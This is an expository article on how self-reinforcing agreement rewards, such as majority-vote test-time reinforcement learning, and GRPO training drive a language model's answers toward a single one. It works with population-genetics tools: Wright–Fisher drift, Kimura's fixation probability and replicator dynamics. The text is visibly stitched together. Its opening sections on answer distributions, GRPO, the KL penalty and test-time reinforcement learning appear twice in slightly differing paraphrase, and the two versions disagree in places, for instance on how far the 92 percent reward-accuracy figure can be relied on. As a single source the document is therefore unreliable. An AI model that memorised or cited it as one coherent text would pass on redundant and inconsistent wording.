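# Fixation and loss of behavioural diversity under self-reinforcing reward in language models

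## Background: answer distributions, agreement rewards and population genetics

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by repeatedly scoring its answers with a reward and raising the probability of those that score well. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for example from an answer key. In recent years, researchers have also trained models on rewards computed from the model's own samples. The model answers one question many times, and each answer's reward increases with the number of other samples that agree with it. This reward is self-reinforcing because an answer's reward rises as it becomes more common, which makes it more common still. Training can end with nearly all the probability on one answer, whether or not it is right.

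Population genetics has long had terms and mathematics for processes like this. A gene exists in several variants, whose frequencies change from generation to generation, partly through selection and partly through chance. Eventually one variant may be the only one left, an outcome geneticists call fixation.

### One question and its answers

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a random choice at each step, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers Sydney 40 percent of the time, Canberra 35 percent, Melbourne 15 percent and Perth 10 percent. These percentages are the model's answer distribution for that question. Sydney is the leader, and Canberra, the correct answer, is the runner-up.

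Training does not change probabilities directly. It changes logits, unbounded scores that a function called the softmax turns into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all answers b.

Only differences between logits count. Sydney's logit exceeds Canberra's by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13, which is a small lead. Giving each answer a logit of its own is a simplification for long responses, where many different chains of reasoning end in the same answer. It is exact when the answer is a single token, as in the multiple-choice experiments of Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*

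### Policy gradients, GRPO and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the policy, written π, is the rule by which the model produces responses; for a language model it is the model's own output distribution. A policy-gradient step draws a group of G responses (rollouts) to a question x, gives each an advantage Â saying how much better or worse than expected it did, and moves the model's parameters θ accordingly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the step as

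Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Â(i) × ∇ log π(y(i) | x),

where η is the learning rate and y(i) the i-th response. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the response more probable. A positive advantage therefore pushes the response up and a negative one pushes it down. In terms of logits the gradient is very simple: for a sampled answer a, it is 1 − p(a) on the logit of a and −p(b) on the logit of every other answer b. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the same form for single tokens.

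The advantage needs a baseline, a notion of what was expected. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the first, to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the group itself:

Â(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model draws eight answers to the Australian question and gets Sydney four times, Canberra twice, and Melbourne and Perth once each. The reward is 1 for each Sydney answer and 0 for the others. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each Sydney answer has advantage +1 and every other answer has −1. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the p terms of the gradient cancel, and each answer's logit changes by η times its share of the group times its advantage. The change is +0.5η for Sydney, −0.25η for Canberra, and −0.125η each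 for Melbourne and Perth. With η = 1, which is much larger than anyone would use, Sydney's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.57 in one step and Canberra's falls from 0.35 to 0.24. If the sample had instead contained four Canberras and two Sydneys, and the reward had gone to Canberra, Canberra's probability would have risen to 0.52 and Sydney's would have fallen to 0.28.

Dividing by the standard deviation triples the step in a nearly unanimous group. If seven of eight samples earn the reward, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, compared with +0.125 and −0.875 without the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness, and reports a proposal to drop the division. It adds that dropping it puts less weight on hard questions with a few correct answers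 among many wrong ones. When all eight samples earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO as first published has two further parts. One clips the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, so that repeated updates on the same samples cannot run away. The other is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

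KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Since nobody can sum over all possible responses, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from the sampled tokens with the expression ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference probability of a token divided by its current probability. That expression is never negative. The *DeepSeekMath* run used groups of 64 and β = 0.04. Counting only the final answer, a move of all the probability to Sydney has a divergence of ln(1/0.40), about 0.92, and so a charge of about 0.04, which is small beside a reward of 1. Some later work leaves the penalty out altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

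### Test-time reinforcement learning

All of this works with any reward, and the best reward for a mathematics problem is a check against the known answer, or label. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why labels run out: they are expensive for people to produce, and once models match or exceed human expertise in a field, reliable labels become hard to get at any price. Unlabelled questions are plentiful by comparison.

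Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed to let the model's own majority stand in for the label. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, goes as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Responses that match this label earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.
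4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

The loop then repeats with the updated model, so each round uses a new vote. The name refers to training on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

Step 3 uses the majority-vote reward, one of a family of agreement rewards. These give an answer a higher reward when more of the model's other samples match it. EMPO, another method in He and colleagues' survey, clusters responses by meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share of the group. In the group of eight above, each Sydney response would receive 0.5, each Canberra response 0.25, and each of the other two 0.125.

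Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for American school students. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although on one of them, the science test GPQA, it slipped from 29.1 to 27.7. The first model's majority answers supply the initial labels, but they did not set a ceiling on accuracy. On another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training beat its majority-vote accuracy before training by more than 20 points. The model changes between votes, and training on one question carries over to others, so some majorities turn from wrong to right.

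The method's success on the AIME is harder to explain, because the majority answer was initially right on only 37 percent of questions. Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong label still gives the correct reward, zero, to every wrong answer that differs from it. The starting model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of its predictions, and 92 percent of the individual rewards were therefore correct, though I would be cautious about relying on that last figure.

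## Background: answer distributions, agreement rewards and population genetics

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for example from an answer key. In recent years researchers have also trained models on rewards computed from the model's own samples. The model answers one question many times, and an answer gets more reward the more of the other samples agree with it. This reward is self-reinforcing because an answer that becomes more common gets more reward, which makes it more common still. Training can end with nearly all the probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

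Population genetics has long had terms and mathematics for processes like this. A gene can have several variants, whose frequencies change from generation to generation, partly through selection and partly by chance. Eventually only one variant may remain, an outcome geneticists call fixation.

### One question and its answers

A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a random choice at each step, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, ends its responses with Sydney 40 percent of the time, Canberra 35 percent, Melbourne 15 percent and Perth 10 percent. These invented numbers are the model's answer distribution for that question. Sydney is the leader, and Canberra, the correct answer, is the runner-up.

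Training does not change probabilities directly. It changes logits, unbounded scores that a function called the softmax turns into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all answers b.

Only differences between logits count. Sydney's logit exceeds Canberra's by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13, which is a small lead. Giving each answer a logit of its own is a simplification for long responses, where many different chains of reasoning end in the same answer. It is exact when the answer is a single token, as in the multiple-choice experiments that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *The Race Is Decided Early!*

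### Policy gradients, GRPO and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the policy, written π, is the rule by which the model produces responses; for a language model it is simply the output distribution. A policy-gradient step draws a group of G responses (rollouts) to a question x, gives each an advantage Â that measures how much better or worse than expected it did, and moves the model's parameters θ accordingly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the step as

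Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Â(i) × ∇ log π(y(i) | x),

where η is the learning rate and y(i) the i-th response. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the response more probable, so a positive advantage pushes the response up and a negative one pushes it down. In terms of logits the gradient is very simple. For a sampled answer a, it is 1 − p(a) on the logit of a and −p(b) on the logit of every other answer b. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the same form for single tokens.

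The advantage needs a baseline, some notion of what was expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the group itself:

Â(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model draws eight answers to the Australian question and gets Sydney four times, Canberra twice, and Melbourne and Perth once each, and that the reward is 1 for each Sydney and 0 for the rest. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each Sydney has advantage +1 and every other answer has advantage −1. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the p terms of the gradient cancel, and each answer's logit changes by η times its share of the group times its advantage. The changes are +0.5η for Sydney, −0.25η for Canberra, and −0.125η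 each for Melbourne and Perth. With η = 1, which is far larger than in real training, Sydney's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.57 in one step and Canberra's falls from 0.35 to 0.24. If the model had instead drawn four Canberras and two Sydneys, and the reward had gone to Canberra, Canberra's probability would have risen to 0.52 and Sydney's would have fallen to 0.28.

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the step when nearly all samples earn the same reward. If seven of eight samples earn the reward, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. Without the division, these would be +0.125 and −0.875, about a third as large. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness, and reports a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would put less weight on hard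 questions where only a few answers are correct. When all eight samples earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the step changes nothing.

GRPO as first published has two further parts. One clips the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, so that repeated updates on the same samples cannot run away. The other is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

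KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Since nobody can sum over all possible responses, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from the sampled tokens with the expression ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference probability of a token divided by its current probability. That expression is never negative. The *DeepSeekMath* run used groups of 64 and β = 0.04. Counting only the final answer, a move of all the probability to Sydney has a divergence of ln(1/0.40), about 0.92, and so a charge of about 0.04, which is small beside a reward of 1. Some later work leaves the penalty out altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

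### Test-time reinforcement learning

All of this works with any reward. For a mathematics problem, the obvious reward is a check against the known answer, but known answers can be hard to get. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains that labels run out because human labelling is expensive and because reliable labels become hard to get once models reach or pass human expertise in a field.

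Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed to let the model's own majority stand in for the label. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, goes as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Responses that match this label earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.
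4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

The loop then repeats, with a new vote from the updated model each round. The name comes from training on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

The majority-vote reward in step 3 belongs to a wider family of agreement rewards, which are higher for answers that appear more often among the model's other samples. EMPO, another method in the survey by He and colleagues, clusters responses by meaning and rewards each response with the fraction of the group that falls in its cluster. In the group of eight above, each Sydney response would receive 0.5, each Canberra response 0.25, and the other two responses 0.125 each.

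Training on majority-vote labels raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for American school students. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, but its score on one of them, the science test GPQA, fell from 29.1 to 27.7. A trained model can exceed the accuracy of the starting model's majority answers, even though those answers are the first labels. On another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training. The majority votes also became more accurate during training.

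Why the method works on the AIME is less obvious, because the majority answer was initially right on only 37 percent of questions. Zuo and colleagues point to a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong label still gives the correct reward, zero, to every wrong answer that differs from it. The starting model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of its predictions, so 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. But when the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The high reward accuracy also depends on the errors being scattered. If one wrong answer made up 60 percent of the samples, at least 60 percent of the rewards would be wrong.

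The gains also shrank with difficulty. When trained separately on each of the five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model has too little prior knowledge.

### The Wright–Fisher model

The simplest model of chance in genetics, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, keeps a population of N gene copies. Each copy in the next generation takes its type from a parent drawn at random from the current generation, with replacement. Nothing favours any type. If type A has frequency p now, the chance that the next generation holds exactly k copies of A is the binomial probability

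C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

Take ten copies, three of them of type A. The next generation holds three A copies on average, but it holds exactly three only about 27 percent of the time, and about 3 percent of the time it holds none. Change that comes only from the luck of the draw is drift. (Mathematicians also use "drift" for the average direction of a random process, which is nearly the opposite idea; the name for that is the mean flow.)

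Drift does not change the average frequency of A across populations, but each population eventually becomes all A or loses A entirely, and then stays that way. At that point the average is still 0.3 and the frequency in each population is either 1 or 0, so A must reach 1 with probability 0.3. By the same argument, any neutral variant's probability of fixation equals its starting frequency.

Diversity falls predictably in the meantime. Heterozygosity, the chance that two random draws from the population differ, starts at 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. In the next generation, two draws pick the same copy with probability 1/10, in which case they agree. Otherwise they pick two copies that were drawn independently from the old generation, so they differ with probability 0.42. Expected heterozygosity therefore falls by a tenth each generation, to about 0.15 after ten. With 1,000 copies, it would fall by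 a thousandth each generation. Real populations don't meet the model's assumptions, so geneticists describe them by effective population size, the size of an ideal population that would show the same amount of drift.

Lost variants come back only through mutation, which turns one type into another, or through migration from a different population. Without either, fixation is permanent. In a language model the softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so experimenters need a threshold above which an answer counts as fixed. Hwang and colleagues set it at 0.95. In the question sets on which they continued training for 300 steps, the model's answer never changed on any of the 1,792 questions that had crossed the threshold. Lock-in is fixation that more training of the same kind does not undo.

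### Selection and the chance of fixation

Selection occurs when some types are expected to leave more offspring than others. Pritchard's textbook chapter *Natural selection* (2023) defines fitness as the expected number of descendants one generation later. If each copy of A has fitness 1 + s and every other copy has fitness 1, then s is A's selection coefficient, and each copy in the next generation is A with probability p(1 + s)/(1 + sp) instead of p. For small s, the expected increase in A's frequency is about s × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and tiny when A is rare or nearly fixed.

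Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how selection and drift combine. He treated the frequency as a continuous random process with a known mean and variance of change per generation and solved for the probability of ending at 1. For a constant advantage s the answer is

u(p) = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns)).

Here N is the number of gene copies. Kimura's N is the number of individuals, each with two copies, so his exponents have a 4 where the exponents here have a 2. As s approaches zero, u(p) approaches p.

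With ten copies, three of them type A, the formula gives A a chance of fixation of about 0.52 if it has a 10 percent advantage, compared with 0.30 if it has none. A 10 percent disadvantage lowers the chance to 0.13. With 100 copies, 30 of them type A, the same advantage makes fixation almost certain (0.998) and the same disadvantage makes it almost impossible. The strength of selection relative to drift depends on the product 2Ns. Pritchard's rule of thumb is that drift nearly overwhelms selection when 2Ns is between about −1 and 1.

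Rare variants are at risk of disappearing even when they are better. Pritchard simulated 1,000 new mutations, each with a 1 percent advantage and each starting as a single copy among 10,000. Only 11 spread through the population. The rest disappeared early by chance, before their advantage had time to add up.

### Two vocabularies

The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Language-model training | Population genetics |
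|---|---|
| Answer to a question | Variant of a gene |
| Probability of the answer | Frequency of the variant |
| Group of G rollouts | Sampled offspring |
| Training step | Generation |
| Reward, compared with the group mean | Fitness, compared with the population mean |
| Exploration that turns up other answers | Mutation |
| Answers from other models or outside data | Migration |
| One answer above 95 percent | Fixation |

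The analogy with population genetics is imperfect. A training step shifts the logits slightly, whereas a Wright–Fisher generation replaces the whole population with the sample, so the noise in training does not follow the binomial law exactly. Fitness is also unusual, because under an agreement reward it rises with an answer's own frequency. Exploration is a weak form of mutation if it only samples answers the model could already produce. Rad and colleagues show that an answer with zero probability stays at zero under GRPO, because it never appears in a group and so is never rewarded.

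Reali and Griffiths (2010) compared language transmission to population genetics in *Words as alleles*, which studied chains of learners in which each learner picks up the frequencies of competing words or forms from the one before. They proved that when the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model. The neutral model alone reproduced the S-shaped curve of language change, the distribution of word frequencies and the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction. More recent work applies the comparison to models trained on the output of earlier models. In the simplest case, where the model learns only how often each word occurs, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds exact Wright–Fisher drift, with the rarest forms the most likely to be lost. Real networks copy less faithfully, and the measurements in *The evolution of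 sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) fit Wright–Fisher drift plus a consistent bias from the network's own training.

None of those chains contains a reward. For selection, the older link runs through the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory,

dp(a)/dt = p(a) × (f(a) − f̄),

in which f(a) is the fitness of type a and f̄ the population's average. Types above the average grow and types below it shrink. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, took a psychological model of learning from the 1950s, in which outcomes change the probability of repeating an action, and showed that with many small steps it turns into this equation. Their working paper attaches conditions to the result.

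Under the ordinary policy gradient, a softmax policy follows the replicator equation only approximately. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the match is exact for the natural gradient, which corrects each step for the shape of the softmax, and calls the ordinary gradient a "warped" replicator. Under the replicator equation, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its reward. Under the ordinary gradient, the rate is the answer's advantage multiplied by its probability. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 percent and its competitors are unrewarded, its logit therefore grows about a hundredth as fast as under the replicator equation, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Ordinary policy-gradient training thus slows the growth of rare answers even without an agreement reward.

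### Measuring diversity

Four quantities describe how much variety an answer distribution has left. The table gives them for the Australian question at the start and after a hypothetical run that leaves Sydney at 0.95, Canberra at 0.03 and the other two at 0.01 each. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and c in its formula is the probability of the correct answer.

| Measure | Formula | Start | After |
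|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | −Σ p(a) log p(a) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Heterozygosity | 1 − Σ p(a)² | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of answers | 1 / Σ p(a)² | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) | c | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| pass@8 | 1 − (1 − c)^8 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The effective number of answers is the number of equally probable answers that would give the same heterozygosity. Like entropy and heterozygosity, it does not depend on which answer is correct. If Canberra had probability 0.95 and Sydney 0.03, the first three rows would not change, but accuracy would rise to 0.95. Pass@k does depend on correctness. Rad and colleagues cite findings that training on verifiable rewards mainly raises pass@1 and can lower pass@k at large k.

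Many papers measure entropy over tokens, which can differ greatly from entropy over answers. A model that words its reasoning in many different ways but always concludes Sydney has high token entropy and zero answer entropy. Pass@k at large k can hide how rarely an answer wins the vote. In the "after" column, Canberra would still appear in 86 percent of batches of 64 samples, but it would win or tie the vote in fewer than one in ten thousand groups of eight. Under a majority-vote reward, an answer gets no reward unless it is chosen as the label.

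## Sampling noise among equally rewarded answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer. For example, a model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 can answer 23 or 29, and an ordinary answer key gives a reward of 1 for either. This reward doesn't depend on how many samples agree (the next section adds that), so it favours neither prime. In a finite population of genes, chance alone would eventually remove one of two equally fit variants. The same problem occurs in evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by breeding candidates. According to *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, a population without enough mutation ends up with a single genome even when there is no selection pressure. In policy-gradient training, the outcome depends on the baseline and on whether the model still makes mistakes.

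### The noise in one update

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE without a baseline, in which each response's advantage is just its reward. Suppose the model answers 23 with probability p, 29 with probability 1 − p, and never anything else, so that every response earns 1. If k of the G samples are 23, the gradient raises the logit of 23 by η(k/G − p) and lowers the logit of 29 by the same amount. The log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) are the difference between the two logits, so they change by

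Δ = 2η(k/G − p).

The count k is binomial, with mean Gp and variance Gp(1 − p), so the change in log-odds has mean 0 and variance 4η²p(1 − p)/G. With p = 1/2, G = 8 and η = 0.1, a group with five 23s and three 29s raises the log-odds by 0.025, which moves p from 0.500 to 0.506. A group with three 23s and five 29s is equally likely and moves p to 0.494.

To compare this with genetics, the noise has to be in terms of p. A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the change in p is 4η²p³(1 − p)³/G. In a Wright–Fisher population of N copies it is p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective population size of the update:

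N_e = G / (4η²p²(1 − p)²).

At p = 1/2, G = 8 and η = 0.1, the effective population size N_e is 3,200. Eight rollouts produce as little drift as 3,200 gene copies because each update moves the model only a small part of the way toward its sample. Doubling the group size doubles N_e, and halving η quadruples it. Here η is the size of a step on a logit. The learning rate in a real run acts on billions of shared weights and doesn't convert directly into η, so no single N_e applies to language-model training in general.

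### Where the match with Wright–Fisher ends

The population size N is constant in a Wright–Fisher population, but here the effective population size N_e grows as one answer takes over. It rises from 3,200 when that answer's probability p is 0.5 to about 25,000 at p = 0.9 and 2 million at p = 0.99. The sampling noise shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, and neither value is an absorbing state.

At p = 0.99, about 92 percent of groups contain only 23s, and each of these raises the log-odds by 0.002. About 7 percent contain one 29, and each of those lowers the log-odds by 0.023. The many small gains and few larger losses cancel on average, however lopsided the distribution has become.

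The log-odds are a martingale, meaning that their expected next value always equals their present value, and no single step exceeds 2η. By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The log-odds cannot settle, because some noise remains at every finite value. In an endless run, the probability of 23 therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1, later the probability of 29 does, and the two keep alternating. The log-odds tend to stay near each extreme for longer as the run continues, because only noise can bring them back, and it weakens as they move further from zero.

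In a continuous approximation with the same G and η, one answer takes about 10,300 steps on average to go from an even split to 95 percent. A Wright–Fisher population of 3,200 would take about 3,200 generations. From 95 percent, the leading answer has a 36 percent chance of falling back to an even split before it reaches 99 percent, compared with 8 percent under Wright–Fisher. Reaching 95 percent, the usual experimental threshold for fixation, therefore does not show lock-in when sampling noise is the only force.

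In a run of 300 steps, the log-odds would typically move by about 0.6, enough to turn an even split into roughly 65:35. Drift of this size would hardly matter. With η = 1 instead of 0.1, N_e at the midpoint falls to 32 and drift is about a hundred times faster.

### Drift under a group-mean baseline

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so a group made up entirely of correct primes doesn't change the model. The counts of 23 and 29 still vary from group to group, but this variation no longer has any effect. When the model gives no wrong answers, the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers therefore stay the same.

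Drift under GRPO thus requires rewards that differ within the group. A faulty checker can produce them. Rad and colleagues describe a checker by J, the rate at which it passes correct responses minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that passes responses at random has J = 0. At J = 0 the mean flow is zero, so all answers, right or wrong, are neutral. But the updates continue, because some samples are rewarded by chance and others aren't.

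The earlier formula still holds in this case. In a mixed group, GRPO's advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G, whichever samples the coin flips reward. For two answers, the change in log-odds then has mean 0 and variance 4η²p(1 − p)/G, the same as for REINFORCE with constant rewards. A group produces no update if all eight flips match, but this happens in only one group in 128.

Rad and colleagues tested the change of sign at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This confirms the direction of the mean flow but doesn't measure drift.

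They also add Wright–Fisher noise to their equations, with a variance proportional to 1/G. This form is correct for the step in the logits. In the two-answer case, the standard deviation of the step in the probabilities is multiplied by a further 2p(1 − p), which prevents p = 0 and p = 1 from being absorbing.

### One wrong answer and the collapse theorem

Wrong answers also make rewards differ within a group, and they do more than add noise. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a model with K good answers that each earn 1 and a single bad answer that earns 0, with a separate logit for each. By their Theorem C.1, if the step is small enough, training with either REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL penalty will, with probability 1, end up giving all the probability to one good answer.

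Dang and colleagues base their proof on three facts. First, the bad answer's logit can only fall, so its probability goes to zero. Second, among the good answers, the logit of a more probable answer has a larger expected gain, which they call a self-enforcing update. Third, the gaps between the logits keep fluctuating as long as no good answer has all the probability. From these facts they argue that the odds against the leading answer shrink on average at every step.

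The theorem fails if there is no bad answer. REINFORCE then produces the endless switching described above, and GRPO never updates the model, so the model doesn't converge to one answer under either algorithm.

The proof has a gap here, in Lemma C.6. Let u be the leader's gain in log-odds over a rival in one step. The step multiplies the rival's odds relative to the leader by exp(−u), so the proof works only if the average of exp(−u) is below 1. But Dang and colleagues show that the average of exp(u) is above 1, which does not imply this. For example, if u is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, both averages are 1.005. More generally, whenever u has mean zero, the average of exp(−u) is at least 1.

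A bad answer gives u a positive mean, which can bring the average below 1. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, this mean is proportional to the bad answer's probability, so it shrinks as training succeeds, while the noise between the good answers remains. The proof therefore doesn't settle what happens late in REINFORCE training. The conclusion still seems right for GRPO. A group without a bad answer contributes neither a mean flow nor noise. In mixed groups, the mean outweighs the noise if the step is small, unless the good answers are nearly tied, in which case noise soon separates them.

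### Why the commonest correct answer wins

The mean is positive because of the form of the softmax gradient. Under REINFORCE, the expected change in the logit of an answer a is η × p(a) × (reward of a − average reward), where p(a) is the answer's probability. If wrong answers have total probability w, the average reward is 1 − w, so a correct answer's logit grows on average by η × p(a) × w per step.

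Suppose 23 has probability 0.40, 29 has 0.20, and the wrong answer 27 has 0.40. The expected logit gains per step are 0.16η for 23 and 0.08η for 29. Both primes earn the same reward, but 23 gains twice as much because it is sampled twice as often. The log-odds of 23 over 29 therefore grow by an expected 0.08η per step, even without sampling noise. GRPO changes the speed of this process, but the expected gains remain proportional to the answers' probabilities.

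Rad and colleagues put this into replicator form. If y(a) is answer a's share of the probability on all correct answers, the mean flow of GRPO is

dy(a)/dt = κ × y(a) × (y(a) − Σ y(b)²), with κ = η × J × w(1 − w)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is the replicator equation with each answer's own share as its fitness, since Σ y(b)² is then the average fitness. In the example the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the average is 5/9, and so 23 grows and 29 shrinks. An ordinary correctness reward, in other words, already favours common correct answers over rare ones. Among wrong answers the sign is reversed. The commoner errors lose ground faster, and the errors that remain become more evenly spread.

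The factor κ goes to zero with w, so the narrowing slows as errors become rarer, and its extent depends on how low the error rate falls. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.40 for 23, 0.20 for 29 and 0.40 for wrong answers, and we follow the expected updates in small steps. The ratio of 23 to 29 rises from 2:1 to about 8:1 when errors have fallen to 1 percent. At 0.1 percent errors, it is about 24:1, and 23 has just passed the 95 percent threshold.

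*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) simulates 300 steps of GRPO on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started out equally probable, one became dominant in each of five runs. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others once. Sampling noise broke the tie, and the mean flow amplified whichever output had got ahead. When the three started in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the most probable one became dominant in every run, but the narrowing was incomplete. The remaining entropy among the correct outputs was 32 percent of the maximum, which implies that the dominant output held roughly 90 percent of their combined probability.

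Under GRPO, a correct answer missing from the sampled group can still gain probability. Lochab and colleagues argue that it can only lose probability, and so go too far in calling the loss of rare correct answers irreversible. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that an unsampled answer's logit gets no direct update, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Its probability therefore depends on what happens to the other answers. Suppose the wrong answer 27 has probability 0.6, the correct answers 23 and 29 have 0.3 and 0.1, and the group contains five 27s and three 23s. With η = 0.1, the step lowers the probability of 27 by more than it raises that of 23, so 29 rises slightly, to 0.101. Once the model is mostly right, these gains stop, and the rare answer loses probability in most of the groups that lack it.

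### Two kinds of gradient

In the analysis by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, GRPO preserves the ratios among correct answers, and only sampling noise can change them. Their result differs from that of Rad and colleagues because they model training as a natural-gradient flow, which lacks the ordinary gradient's extra factor of the answer's own probability. All correct answers have the same advantage, so without that factor their logits rise at the same rate.

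The Wright–Fisher model also applies again under the natural gradient. For the two primes without a baseline, the change in p is η(k/G − p), so N_e is G/η² at every value of p, or 800 with the numbers used above. The noise no longer fades faster than in genetics, and each run converges permanently to one answer. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar accordingly derive an equation with Wright–Fisher noise, in which the batch size replaces the population size.

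With a separate logit for each answer and ordinary gradient steps, Rad's version is correct, and the toy runs agree with it. A real language model fits neither version exactly, because its responses share weights, so a step that reinforces one response also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this coupling by comparing the gradients of correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for MATH-500 problems. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other. This gives some support for treating a solution method as one competing type, as the theory does, even though no two responses are identical word for word.

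### Reinforcement bias under a KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty toward the starting model changes where training ends. In Theorem C.10, Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the good answers end in the same proportions to one another as they started, so none displaces the others and the rare ones stay relatively rare.

The reason is visible in the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use for their own analysis:

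π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Every correct response has r = 1, so the formula multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. Gai and colleagues use this to prove that a correct response gains probability in proportion to its initial probability, which they call reinforcement bias. If a weak penalty leaves the wrong answer 27 with almost none of its initial 0.40 probability, 23 rises from 0.40 to 0.67 and 29 from 0.20 to 0.33. The gain for 23 is twice the gain for 29, but the ratio of their probabilities is still 2:1.

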